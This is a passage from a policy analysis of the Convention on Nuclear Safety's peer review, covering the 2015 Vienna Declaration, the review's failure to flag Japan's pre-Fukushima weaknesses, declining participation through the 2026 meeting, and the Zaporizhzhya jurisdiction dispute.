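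At the review meeting in spring 2014, the parties debated the amendment for eight days without agreeing on it. A two-thirds majority of those present then voted to hold a diplomatic conference on it within a year. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, said that his side had not "crossed the finishing line yet" (ENSI, 2014). WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators that Wanner also chaired, emphasised the strong support from Europe. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them by calling a vote, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* (October 2014).

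The most serious of several objections came from countries with old reactors. They argued that the amendment would force these plants to close, because adding state-of-the-art features would be prohibitively expensive or technically impossible. Hibbs traces this objection partly to a difference in regulatory philosophy. European governments had for years made owners upgrade their plants continually, which they could do because regulated monopolies could absorb the cost. American plants sold electricity in more competitive markets, and their regulator had preferred cheaper and less intrusive measures that it and the industry considered effective.

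Spending after Fukushima illustrates the gap. Bloomberg reported that EDF, the French operator, was spending about €10 billion ($13 billion) on extra safety features for its 59 reactors, including reinforced bunkers for backup power and emergency cooling systems to contain a meltdown. American utilities expected to spend about $3 billion on portable generators and cooling reserves for roughly 100 reactors. That is about $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States. However, the two totals may not cover the same kinds of work, and industry estimates put the ratio closer to four or five to one. The figures also do not show which approach prevents more harm per dollar, since a portable generator might prevent most of the damage that a bunker would at a fraction of the price.

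The United States denied that cost was its motive. Bloomberg's *EU Said to Bow to U.S. Pressure to Limit Nuclear Safety Upgrades* reports its position that its safety controls were adequate. That position is hard to separate from a concern about cost, since a government that considers its controls adequate will naturally see further spending as wasteful. American officials did worry that the amendment would make their country seem to take safety less seriously, and that this would hurt its industry.

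Reactor vendors also had commercial worries. Hibbs gives the example of the Westinghouse AP1000, which is meant to hold molten fuel inside the reactor vessel after a severe accident, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 catch it in a separate structure outside. Detailed rules written later under the amendment might have favoured one design over the others, and vendors pressed their governments to make sure the rules would not favour a competitor's.

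Other objections concerned the treaty itself. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* reports that a senior State Department official compared the amendment to putting "a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen". The official meant that a treaty designed for incentives could not carry such binding obligations, and predicted that the attempt would divide the parties and distract them from real problems. Russia and Canada also opposed the amendment. Russia had favoured compulsory standards only three years earlier, which suggests that its opposition had more to do with this amendment than with a fixed view of sovereignty.

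According to diplomats who spoke to Bloomberg, China and India gave the European effort some support in October 2014 because such requirements cost less to meet when a reactor is new. The age of governments' reactors therefore seems to have mattered a good deal in the dispute, not just how much they valued sovereignty.

The argument about ratification was the hardest for Switzerland to answer. An amendment needed a two-thirds majority to pass and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties, which in 2015 meant 58 of 77. Even then, it would have bound only the states that ratified it. Governments had adopted an amendment to the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material in 2005, and ten years later it had still not entered into force. One senior American official also said that a ratification campaign would have distracted the parties from getting every country to participate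 fully in the reviews (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

### The conference of February 2015

Rafael Mariano Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and later head of the IAEA, chaired a working group that met eight times before the conference. Its participants wanted the conference to proceed by consensus, and the conference later agreed. This gave every opponent a veto, although the treaty would have allowed a two-thirds vote. The group could not agree on the Swiss text, and Grossi proposed a declaration instead.

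By late January 2015 European governments were helping to draft a compromise that would not force costly upgrades. "The European Union simply blinked," said Henry Sokolski, who directed an American non-proliferation centre. Switzerland agreed not to insist on its amendment. The conference lasted one day, 9 February, and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus.

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
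|---|---|---|
| New plants | Aim to prevent accidents, mitigate their effects, and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site | Aim to prevent accidents, mitigate releases that could cause long-term contamination off site, and avoid early releases or ones large enough to require long-term protective measures |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives, to identify and carry out appropriate improvements | Assess safety regularly throughout the plant's life, to identify improvements oriented towards the objective for new plants; carry out "reasonably practicable or achievable" ones in a timely manner |
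| National rules | No separate provision | Take account of relevant IAEA standards and, as appropriate, of good practices from review meetings |
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify | A political commitment |
| Start | After ratification by three-quarters of the parties | Immediately, for all parties |

Wanner defended the outcome in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. He pointed out that the Declaration is in some respects more specific than the amendment, particularly on early and large releases and on regular assessments. He also thought that forcing a vote would have been counterproductive. The countries likely to accept the amendment either had no nuclear plants or already had similar requirements in their own law, as did Switzerland and most of the European Union, including France. The United States, China and India could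 have declined to ratify, which would have left a large share of the world's reactors outside the new rule.

Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Wanner as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's English text, he says that the goal would not have been achieved without the major nuclear countries' consent, which defends the compromise. Bloomberg's version may be a mistranslation. By contrast, France's regulator called the outcome a setback because it did not strengthen the parties' legal obligations, according to Hibbs.

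Russia's delegate, Grigory Berdennikov, was instead pleased that the parties had preserved the Convention's integrity and avoided a split, which he counted as a main achievement (*Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*, 2015). Grossi had similarly warned against a two-tier or two-speed regime when he opened the conference. The American envoy, Eliot Kang, described the Declaration as a political commitment to reinvigorate the Convention's principles.

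Wanner's reasoning about a vote was probably right, and it is a problem for both schools. Compliance with a binding amendment would have been excellent, because only countries that already met it would have ratified it. Downs and colleagues described this selection problem. Their argument explains why the parties' good compliance with a modest treaty proves little, but it offers no way to get reluctant states to accept a demanding one. Washington's expectation that obligations would become firmer as norms matured did not come true either, at least in law. After nearly two decades of the treaty and a second catastrophic accident, the parties agreed on a safety objective but would not make it binding.

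### What "reasonably practicable" leaves open

For existing plants, the Declaration mainly adds an objective towards which safety improvements should be oriented. Article 14 of the Convention already required safety assessments throughout a plant's life, and Article 6 already required reasonably practicable improvements "as a matter of urgency", which sounds stricter than the Declaration's "in a timely manner". The parties adopted the Declaration's principles only to guide them "as appropriate".

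The Declaration leaves at least three matters under "reasonably practicable" to each government: how much a regulator should make an operator spend to reduce a given risk, how long the operator may take, and whose losses count. The third can decide the outcome in the example above. A regulator that counts only damage at home compares a cost of 60 with a benefit of 50 and finds the upgrade unreasonable. If it also counts damage abroad, the benefit is 100 and the same upgrade is clearly worthwhile.

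According to Bloomberg, American rules do not require plants to invest in new safety equipment that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges too expensive. France required bunkers and emergency cooling systems. Both governments could report in good faith that they had made every reasonably practicable improvement.

A fixed list of required upgrades would suit some plants badly. The same change may be easy in one design and nearly impossible in another, and it makes little sense to rebuild a plant that will close in two years. Operators can also compensate for some design weaknesses by changing how they run the plant, as the United States observes. But the parties could have allowed for these differences and still agreed on how to decide which upgrades to require. The Declaration does not, for example, require regulators to count damage in other countries, or to publish the improvements they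 rejected and the reasons.

### How later meetings treated the Declaration

The parties made the Declaration part of the review. Each national report had to summarize the measures planned or taken to improve existing plants. The seventh review meeting, in 2017, was to examine how parties had incorporated suitable technical criteria and standards into their national rules. The German Environment Ministry presented the reporting duty as a central result of the conference. The parties also asked the IAEA to consider incorporating the Declaration's technical elements into its safety standards.

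The parties reaffirmed their commitment to the principles in 2023, at a meeting that combined the eighth and ninth reviews, and agreed that the principles should continue to guide their actions. In a short paragraph of their April 2026 summary report, they stated that national reports "confirmed continued alignment with these principles".

That is weak evidence of better reactors, because it means only that governments described their own conduct as consistent with the Declaration. The paragraph gives neither the number of plants upgraded nor examples of improvements that regulators had rejected as impracticable. The statements on the Declaration in the country review reports might reveal more, but they are confidential. Governments are still reporting on the Declaration after eleven years, but its effect on old plants is much harder to establish.

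### Three questions of fact

Part of the dispute concerns values, especially how much control a state should keep over a hazard it shares with its neighbours. Much of the rest depends on three questions that the historical record can help answer.

- **Does the review find weaknesses?** Supporters of incentives expect informed peers to notice serious problems in a country's reports and answers, even if the country can then ignore them. If reviewers regularly miss such problems, better publicity or more aid will not help much, and the argument for inspection becomes stronger. If they notice them and governments do nothing, the fault lies in the follow-up.
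- **Do the states that matter take part?** The main argument for modest duties is that they bring in countries that would refuse stricter ones. That benefit depends on countries with reactors submitting candid reports and answering questions, and on the process continuing to work when parties are in serious conflict. A long list of members who do not participate would be worth much less.
- **Does stronger review do better?** Critics assume that visits to plants, or legally binding standards, would uncover more problems and get more of them fixed. On-site missions and European law allow a partial comparison. If they produce improvements that the Convention's review did not, the limits accepted in 1994 and again in 2015 have had a real cost. If they mostly confirm what regulators already knew, the case for making them compulsory is weaker.

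## Did the review detect the weaknesses that led to Fukushima?

Japan is a strong test of whether informed peers notice serious problems. It had money, experienced engineers and 54 operating reactors, and it had submitted a report for every review meeting. The other parties reviewed it in April 2008 and were due to review it again weeks after the accident of 11 March 2011. If they missed the main weaknesses in a country that cooperated this fully, they would probably do worse with a government that wanted to hide problems.

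### What failed at the plant and at the regulator

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's north-east coast cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the plant needed electricity for its cooling systems. Emergency diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them, along with switchboards and some of the batteries. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted over the following days.

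The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a much smaller wave. The original design assumed a tsunami of about 3.1 metres above sea level, based on the 1960 tsunami from Chile. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and the water in 2011 reached roughly 14 to 15 metres.

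TEPCO's own staff had come close to predicting the tsunami's height. In 2008 they calculated that a large earthquake off Fukushima, of a kind a government research body had considered possible, could cause a tsunami as high as 15.7 metres at the site. Managers treated the result as tentative and asked for more study before building any defences. TEPCO gave the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

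Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power, mainly through its Agency for Natural Resources and Energy. The government planned for nuclear plants to supply at least 30 to 40 percent of Japan's electricity from 2030. Article 8 of the Convention requires regulation and promotion to be effectively separate, but it does not require separate ministries, so Japan could argue that it complied.

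The two weaknesses were connected, because a regulator can order an operator to protect a plant. A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power to the plant. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the danger but did not order it to act. The commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

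### What Japan told the other parties

Before the 2008 meeting, Japan assured the other parties that NISA was effectively independent of the agencies that promoted nuclear energy. It explained this more fully in its *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010). The minister of METI had the legal power to license plants but delegated the work to NISA. NISA made decisions itself or consulted the minister on them, without involving the energy agency. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body in the Cabinet Office, audited NISA's work and could send recommendations through the prime minister.

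The same chapter describes NISA as a "special organization" of the energy agency and includes a chart that places both under the minister. Any delegate could therefore see that the person with legal power over reactor safety also led the ministry that promoted reactors. NISA wrote the report, including the account of its own independence, with help from the energy agency and the electricity companies' federation, both of which it was supposed to be independent of.

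Japan's account of natural hazards consisted largely of rules, which did not show reviewers how high a wave a particular plant could survive. In 2007 Japan told the parties that a reactor site must have no history or prospect of events likely to cause a serious accident. The most important equipment had to withstand the worst expected natural conditions, including tsunamis. A guide revised in September 2006 also required designers to consider tsunamis that accompany an earthquake, and NISA had told operators to re-evaluate the seismic safety of existing plants against the guide.

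In 2007 Japan described a severe accident, one that badly damages the reactor core, as technologically inconceivable given the protections already in place. Operators had voluntarily prepared for one anyway, and one of their measures was to borrow electricity from a neighbouring reactor. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami cut the power to Units 1 to 4 together, so none could supply the others. A generator at Unit 6 survived and supplied Unit 5. Even without knowing about TEPCO's wave calculations, an experienced reviewer could have asked in 2008 what would happen if one event disabled several neighbouring units.

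Peers also had a recent warning that Japanese hazard estimates could be badly wrong. In July 2007 an earthquake struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant. According to the Government of Japan, acceleration at the base of Unit 1 reached 680 gal, when the designers had assumed a maximum of 273. TEPCO found 3,600 defects and considered 85 of them important for safety. Japan reported all this openly and hosted three IAEA missions to study the damage. But the reactors had shut down safely, so the event could also be taken as proof that Japanese plants had large safety margins.

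A more specific warning was public in Japan. The 2010 report lists a working group on earthquakes, tsunamis and geology among the expert bodies that advised NISA. In June 2009 one of its members, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura, asked why TEPCO's re-evaluation of Fukushima Daiichi had not considered the earthquake of 869, which had caused a huge tsunami on the same coast. The exchange was on record, in Japanese, 15 months before NISA completed the report. A foreign regulator with a Japanese speaker on its staff could have found it, but it had dozens of reports to read and little reason to look.

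### What the reviewers asked Japan to do

Foreign regulators had examined NISA in person ten months before the 2008 meeting. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) records a visit on 25–30 June 2007 by ten experts from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste, then head of the French regulator. They interviewed officials at NISA and other organisations, watched an inspection and visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa about two weeks before the earthquake there.

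The team found that the responsibilities of Japan's various nuclear bodies "seem intertwined" and recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It judged that NISA was, in line with the IAEA's requirements, "effectively independent" of the energy agency, which promoted nuclear power. It made only a suggestion, which is weaker than a recommendation, that the law could reflect this independence more clearly.

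That judgement looks too generous. The IAEA team noted that METI as a whole, not just the energy agency inside it, promoted nuclear energy. The team relied on the minister's legal duty to put safety before promotion if the two conflicted. That duty is worth having, but the IAEA requirement the team was applying is meant to let regulators make judgements without pressure from conflicting interests. Under the team's finding, NISA still answered to a minister who had such an interest.

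The parties discussed the same subject the next year and noted that in some countries the separation between regulation and promotion "may not be fully effective" and needed further attention, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008). They did not name the countries. Japan may have been one of them, but its officials could read the passage as referring to other countries.

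The challenges that Japan's own country group gave it in 2008 are public because Japan listed them in its next report, with its answers.

| Challenge from the 2008 review | Japan's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Act on the 2007 IAEA mission's advice and prepare for a follow-up visit | An advisory committee had identified the issues; NISA had postponed the visit planned for February 2010 |
| Re-evaluate seismic safety under the 2006 guide | Operators were making progress, and NISA was evaluating their results |
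| Assess the safety of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Two of the seven units were running again |
| Complete the reform of plant inspections | A new system took effect in January 2009 |
| Improve periodic safety reviews, taking into account the possibility of back-fitting | NISA had issued a guideline, but the reviews still did not cover plant design and Japan had no back-fitting system |
| Make more use of risk estimates in regulation | NISA had begun using them to judge how serious inspection findings were |
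| Reduce workers' total radiation dose | Japan was considering what to do |

The list covers NISA's place in the ministry only through the mission's advice, and it contains no separate challenge about tsunamis. Much of the list concerns work Japan had already started. NISA had begun its inspection reform in 2005, and operators had been re-evaluating seismic safety since 2006. In those cases the review mostly gave Japan a deadline for reporting progress.

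The challenge on back-fitting went further. Back-fitting means making an existing plant meet a newer safety standard. Without it, a regulator can tighten the rules for new reactors and leave old ones as they are. The Government of Japan replied that back-fitting "has not been institutionalized" because its plants had been built with enough margin. It added that it reassessed safety whenever it learned something relevant to existing designs.

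In his 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA's Director General concluded that Japanese regulation had fallen short of international practice in four notable areas: periodic safety reviews, re-evaluating hazards, managing severe accidents, and safety culture. Reviewers had touched on the first two. They had raised periodic reviews with Japan three years before the tsunami, and had also asked for progress on the seismic re-evaluation, which under the 2006 guide should eventually have included tsunamis.

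Japan said it postponed the follow-up mission so that it could carry out the advisory committee's proposals first, which would give the mission more to assess. That is reasonable on its face, but because of the delay, the mission had not returned to check on NISA when the tsunami came.

The country group's 2008 report on Japan and the discussion behind it are confidential. A delegate may have asked about sea defences and received a reassuring answer. The group may also have considered a challenge on NISA's independence and dropped it when Japan objected, since every challenge required consensus. The written questions about Japan's 2010 report would be especially revealing, because other governments should have submitted them before the earthquake. The 2008 meeting called it good practice to publish such questions and the answers, but the country that receives the questions decides whether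 to do so.

### Missing information, weak pressure or no power to compel

The review could have failed because the reports lacked the necessary information, because peers saw the problem but did not press Japan, or because they pressed and Japan was free to do nothing. Each explanation fits a different part of the evidence.

The review missed the tsunami estimate mainly because NISA did not have it. NISA wrote the national report in September 2010 and did not receive the 15.7-metre figure until March 2011. A delegate could have asked Japan for TEPCO's latest calculations, but NISA would have had to get them from the company before answering. Inspectors with a right to see company documents might have found the estimate if they had known to ask for it.

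But reviewers could have doubted the plant's defences without that number. James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that the plant could have survived if Japan had followed international best practice. They pointed to historical evidence that very large tsunamis strike the region about once in a thousand years, which is too often for a hazard that can melt several reactors. Some remedies were fairly simple, such as moving emergency power supplies to higher ground or putting them in watertight rooms.

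In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France, and French operators then strengthened their flood defences. France therefore had good reason to ask Japan in the peer review what would happen if water rose above the assumed height, but we cannot tell whether it asked.

The failure over the regulator was more likely due to weak pressure, since Japan's reports contained the relevant facts and the parties knew by 2008 that separation was a problem in some countries. Reviewers may have sympathised too readily with their colleagues, as Washington feared. Delegates also knew that countries organise their governments differently, and they may have hesitated to call an arrangement deficient just because it differed from their own.

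The IAEA mission may have made the other parties more hesitant to question NISA's independence. Japan cited the mission's favourable judgement to them as evidence of that independence, so a delegate who disagreed would have had to contradict a team of senior regulators that had just spent a week in the country. A lenient outside review can do harm by giving a government a respectable answer to later criticism.

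Peers did press Japan on back-fitting, and Japan openly declined. The Convention's procedure required only an explanation, and the next chance to respond was in April 2011. The re-evaluation of existing plants had a similar weakness. The parliamentary commission found that NISA had allowed TEPCO to put off its final report on Fukushima Daiichi until 2016. Article 6 calls for urgent improvements, but neither the review nor NISA set a deadline for them.

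Of the three failures, the one concerning the regulator probably mattered most. A strong regulator could have demanded TEPCO's calculations, set a deadline for the re-evaluation and required watertight generator rooms even without a general back-fitting law. It would have made up for much of what foreign reviewers could not see or compel.

Moving NISA out of METI would not have been enough to create such a regulator. The parliamentary commission found that NISA lacked expertise and that the industry had captured it, so that it served the companies it was meant to control. This can happen in any ministry and does not show on an organisation chart. The IAEA team came closer to identifying this problem than to identifying the problem of NISA's place within METI. It urged NISA to keep its relations with industry frank and open "yet formal", and to pay more attention to human and organisational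 causes of accidents. But it offered this as advice on improving a sound system, and few readers would have taken it as a warning.

### The defence that nobody asked the review to check a sea wall

Defenders of the Convention can fairly say that finding the tsunami risk was not the review's job. The parties repeated in 2008 that their task was not to review individual plants, and they could hardly have done so. According to the IAEA, 55 parties attended, in six groups that met for five and a half days. That left little more than half a day per country on average, and Japan had over 50 reactors. NISA was responsible for checking the height of a sea wall, and it had inspectors at every site and the power to stop a reactor.

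This reply still leaves the question of whether the review examined NISA well enough. A review that leaves individual plants to the national regulator must examine closely whether that regulator is independent and competent. Articles 7 and 8 deal with national regulation, and the delegates were best qualified to judge this subject because most of them were regulators themselves. They had the organisation chart, the legal description and the IAEA team's findings.

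Defenders can also argue that hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In 2008 Japan's plants had a respectable operating record, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had just survived shaking well beyond its design. The reviewers still raised back-fitting, and they might have persuaded Japan to adopt it after a few more review cycles. But Japan's answer in 2010 defended the existing policy and gave no date for reconsidering it.

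### What changed after the accident

The fifth review meeting opened in Vienna on 4 April 2011, while TEPCO was still trying to cool the reactors. The parties agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting the following year on the lessons of the accident. In June 2011 Japan told the IAEA that NISA's lack of independence from METI had hampered a quick response to the disaster, though nine months earlier it had described the same arrangement to the other parties as an effective separation.

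At the extraordinary meeting in August 2012, the parties revised the review's guidelines and agreed on a list of safety objectives, which included regulators that are independent in practice. They also set up a working group to make the review more effective and transparent. They kept the convention's reliance on incentives.

Japan changed its own system much more. Its parliament abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and transferred their work to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened on 19 September 2012. Five commissioners lead it, and it is attached to the Ministry of the Environment. The reform took the regulator out of METI and ended the overlap between the two safety bodies, which the 2007 mission had wanted Japan to clarify.

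The new law also introduced back-fitting. Standards that took effect in July 2013 required stronger protection against tsunamis and severe accidents, and existing reactors had to meet them before they could restart. With these changes, Japan had acted on what its peers raised in 2008.

An IAEA mission examined the new authority in January 2016. It praised the authority's independence and transparency but advised Japan to make inspections more effective and to recruit and train more specialists. Parliament amended the inspection law in 2017, and a new inspection system began in April 2020. This time a follow-up mission took place, in January 2020, and it found considerable progress.

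The authority has also shown that it will refuse an operator. In November 2024 it rejected an application to restart Unit 2 at Tsuruga because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was its first rejection under the 2013 standards and concerned the kind of site hazard that NISA had let TEPCO postpone studying. The decision is better evidence of independence than a description of the law, though one decision does not prove that the independence will last.

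The *National Report of Japan for the tenth Review Meeting* (2025) is the Japanese government's latest submission to the review, written for the April 2026 meeting. Its introduction has a section on the long-term recovery of the contaminated areas. As in 2008, outsiders depend on Japan to disclose what its peers thought of the report.

The timing suggests that the accident caused the main reforms, not the review. Foreign regulators advised Japan on the structure of its safety bodies in 2007 and raised back-fitting in 2008, but Japan had changed neither by March 2011. Eighteen months after the tsunami, it had a new regulator and a law providing for back-fitting. The earlier reviews may have helped by giving reformers an international standard to cite and a list of known deficiencies, but I know of no evidence that they would have led to either reform without the accident.

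The 2017 inspection reform is better evidence for outside review, because Japan acted within about a year of the mission's advice, without a new disaster forcing it to. But the advice came from experts who had visited the country and watched inspectors at work, and the government had recently seen the harm a weak regulator could allow.

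## Who takes part in the review, and what happens when states disagree

Japan reported fully and on time, but the review still missed much of what mattered. Reviewers have even less information when a country reports late, ignores their questions or stays away. The case for the Convention's modest duties also depends on which countries take part.

Of the 98 parties, 87 attended the tenth review meeting in April 2026. According to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 13 parties filed no national report, 11 filed late, and 33 asked no written questions. Parties answered 156 of the 5,481 written questions late and left 79 unanswered.

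The next table compares this with four earlier meetings. The figures come from the parties' summary reports for 2008, 2023 and 2026, a 2011 IAEA announcement, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (2017). Percentages are shares of the parties at the time.

| Meeting | Parties | Attended | No report | Late report | No written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
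| 2008 | 61 | 55 (90%) | 4 (7%) | – | – |
| 2011 | 72 | 61 (85%) | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 80 | 77 (96%) | 1 (1%) | 21 (26%) | 21 (26%) |
| 2023 | 91 | 81 (89%) | 8 (9%) | 9 (10%) | 30 (33%) |
| 2026 | 98 | 87 (89%) | 13 (13%) | 11 (11%) | 33 (34%) |

More countries attend than ever, but the share of parties attending has fallen since 2017 and was flat between the last two meetings. The share that files no report rose at each of those two meetings. However, 76 percent of parties reported on time in 2026, up from 73 percent in 2017.

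Participation is also lower than attendance. Eight of the 87 parties present in 2026 gave no presentation to their country group, which leaves 79, or 81 percent of all parties to the convention. In 2023, 78 parties (86 percent) attended both the meeting and their own group's sessions, and in 2017, 74 did (93 percent). The definitions differ slightly, but the share has clearly fallen.

New members explain only part of this. Seven countries joined between the 2023 and 2026 meetings, and all except Liberia filed a report. Five more of the 13 non-reporters joined too late to be counted in 2017. The other seven were already parties then, and all of them except Libya reported that year.

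### Which countries are missing

All 37 parties with a nuclear power plant in operation, under construction or permanently shut down attended the review in 2026 and filed a report, and only China among them filed late. Of the other 61 parties, 13 filed no report and about half asked no questions.

That is a much better result for the incentive approach than the totals suggest. At a special session in 2017, led by Geoffrey Emi-Reynolds of Ghana, the parties discussed why countries without nuclear plants participated poorly. They found that governments had more pressing uses for their money and sometimes did not understand what they had agreed to. Many of these countries also lacked an independent regulator or enough qualified people to write a report and comment on others. Chayes and Chayes would expect problems like these to be behind non-compliance.

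The response to parties that do not take fully part has been mild. According to CNSC (2017), a presentation by Canada's nuclear regulator, the president of that year's review meeting directly contacted the governments and regulators of parties that had stayed away, skipped their group sessions or sent only a local diplomat. The parties also proposed workshops, expert visits and help from more experienced countries. The number of parties that did not submit a report still rose from one to 13 in nine years.

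The absence of a state without nuclear plants can still matter. Moldova has no plants but lies between Romania and Ukraine, which both do. In 2026 it asked no questions and filed no report, so its peers had no current written account of its emergency plans under Article 16.

Among countries with reactors, a few gaps are more serious. China's report was late, and foreign regulators have particular reason to read it because China is building more reactors than any other country. The parties did not record how late the report was. A delay of a few days would have done little harm, but several weeks would have used up much of the time for written questions.

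Bangladesh, which was building its first nuclear plant, at Rooppur, was one of three parties that left questions unanswered. The other two, Lebanon and Tunisia, had filed no reports to question, so most of the 79 unanswered questions were probably for Bangladesh. It had also missed the 2008 meeting and its group's session in 2023. It did give a presentation in 2026, where other delegates could question it in person. But peer review should be most useful to an inexperienced regulator like Bangladesh's, which is preparing to oversee its first power reactor, and written answers give its peers something to check later.

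Mexico, which operates two reactors, asked no questions in 2026, and Armenia, which operates one, asked none in 2023. In 2017 a diplomat from Mexico's mission in Vienna gave the country's presentation without enough technical support to answer questions well. In 2023 the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety also complained that some answers had no technical substance, so even a high response rate is weak evidence of how much reviewers learned.

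The Convention's modest duties have attracted every country that operates nuclear plants except Iran. It has 98 parties, and six other countries have signed without ratifying, but Iran has done neither. In April 2011 the parties included every country with an operating nuclear plant, according to the IAEA's *Parties to Nuclear Safety Convention Complete Fifth Review Meeting* (2011). That September, Iran's reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, began supplying electricity. Bushehr is much closer to Kuwait City than to Tehran. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, across the Gulf, are all parties, but the Convention gives them no right to information about the plant because Iran never accepted the duty to provide it.

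### Uneven standards between country groups

Even countries that take part fully are not all treated the same. The parties raised the differences between country groups as a problem in 2023, and these differences remained in 2026 despite the new checklists.

This makes the totals hard to interpret. The groups recorded 201 challenges in 2023 and 164 in 2026, although about the same number of countries presented. Suggestions fell from 61 to 57, while good practices rose from four in 2017 to 15 in 2023 and 22 in 2026. Reactors may have become safer, but shorter sessions may have left less time to find problems, or groups may have become more generous. The 2023 meeting also combined two review cycles, so it may have had more problems to record.

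The 2017 president's report shows how such differences can arise. Some countries proposed their own good practices and challenges, while others waited for the group to propose them. Some groups put off approving their reports until the end of the day to avoid disrupting other presentations, and by then not all members were always present. The meeting's senior officers decided that agreement among those present was enough, since the guidelines did not require a quorum. A few delegations gave nearly the same presentation as in 2014.

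These inconsistencies weaken peer pressure. If a country receives four challenges and its neighbour receives one, its finance minister cannot tell whether the country's reactors are worse or its review group was stricter. An official who dislikes a finding can blame the draw that assigned the country to that group. In 2026 the parties asked the meeting's president and vice-presidents to survey how effective the review process is, focusing on the recent changes.

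### The dispute over Zaporizhzhya

The Zaporizhzhya plant in southern Ukraine is Europe's largest nuclear power plant, with six reactors. Russian forces seized it in March 2022. Russia later claimed to have annexed the surrounding region, and it claimed in its national report for the 2026 meeting that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction.

Ukraine told the other parties that it could only partially meet its obligations because it had lost control of one of its nuclear installations through armed conflict. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the IAEA Director General Discussed the Situation* (President of Ukraine, 2026), an official account of a meeting two days after the review closed, calls the plant "temporarily occupied".

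Ukraine also aligned itself with a statement by 26 EU states and Euratom, as did ten other countries, including Canada, Japan and Moldova. They called Russia's claim to jurisdiction over the plant legally invalid and told Russia to return the plant to Ukraine's control. They complained that the Ukrainian regulator could no longer enter the site, and said all six reactors should stay in cold shutdown, as the regulator had ordered and the IAEA had recommended.

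The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant. It asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting on the grounds that a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant cannot report on it credibly. The UK also cited what it described as the IAEA's consistent position that Zaporizhzhya is a Ukrainian nuclear installation.

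Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was more cautious about what the meeting should do. In 2023 he had asked the parties to consider the situation in Ukraine and whether existing safety instruments were adequate for it. In 2026 he again said that armed conflict should not compromise nuclear safety, but he urged delegates to keep to technical matters and take geopolitical disputes to the appropriate forums. The meeting's president, Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan, also called for a "non-political environment".

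But the plant's technical condition depended on the war. On 31 March, two groups of European regulators warned in the *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026) that Zaporizhzhya and other Ukrainian sites had frequently lost all power from the grid. Nuclear plants are not designed to run on emergency diesel generators for long periods, and at Fukushima reactors melted down after the generators failed as well. The environmental organisation Bellona reports that Zaporizhzhya's backup power line was disconnected on 16 April, while the country groups were meeting in Vienna, and again ten days later.

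### Why the treaty cannot settle it

The Convention places responsibility for safety on "the State having jurisdiction" over a nuclear installation, and Article 2 defines a party's installations as the civil nuclear plants under its jurisdiction. The Convention does not define jurisdiction or specify who decides when two parties claim the same plant. In peacetime this rarely matters, because one state has both the legal right to regulate a plant and physical control of it, but at Zaporizhzhya Ukraine has the legal right while Russia has physical control.

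Accepting Russia's report would have lent some support to the annexation, which the UN General Assembly had declared invalid in October 2022, because the report claimed that the plant was under Russian jurisdiction. The best argument for accepting the report is practical. The people running the plant answer to Russia, so a report from Ukraine cannot fully describe the plant's present condition, and nobody accounts for what happens inside unless someone questions Russia. But the parties could have asked Russia for information as an occupying power, without accepting its claim to jurisdiction.

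The UK based its objection on Article 4, which requires each party to implement its obligations through its own national law. The article does not specify whose law applies at a disputed plant, so the UK was assuming an answer to the main question. General international law supports that answer, since military occupation does not transfer sovereignty, but the Convention has no court that could apply that law.

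The EU statement argues that Russia acts against ten of the treaty's articles by preventing Ukraine from fulfilling them. The articles cover matters such as inspection, an independent regulator, qualified staff and emergency plans. But they set out a state's duties for its own plants, and none of them directly forbids attacking or seizing another state's. Nearly all these governments insist that Zaporizhzhya is Ukrainian, and if so, most of the listed duties there fall on Ukraine. The parties could examine Russia's compliance with those duties directly only if they accepted its claim to the plant.

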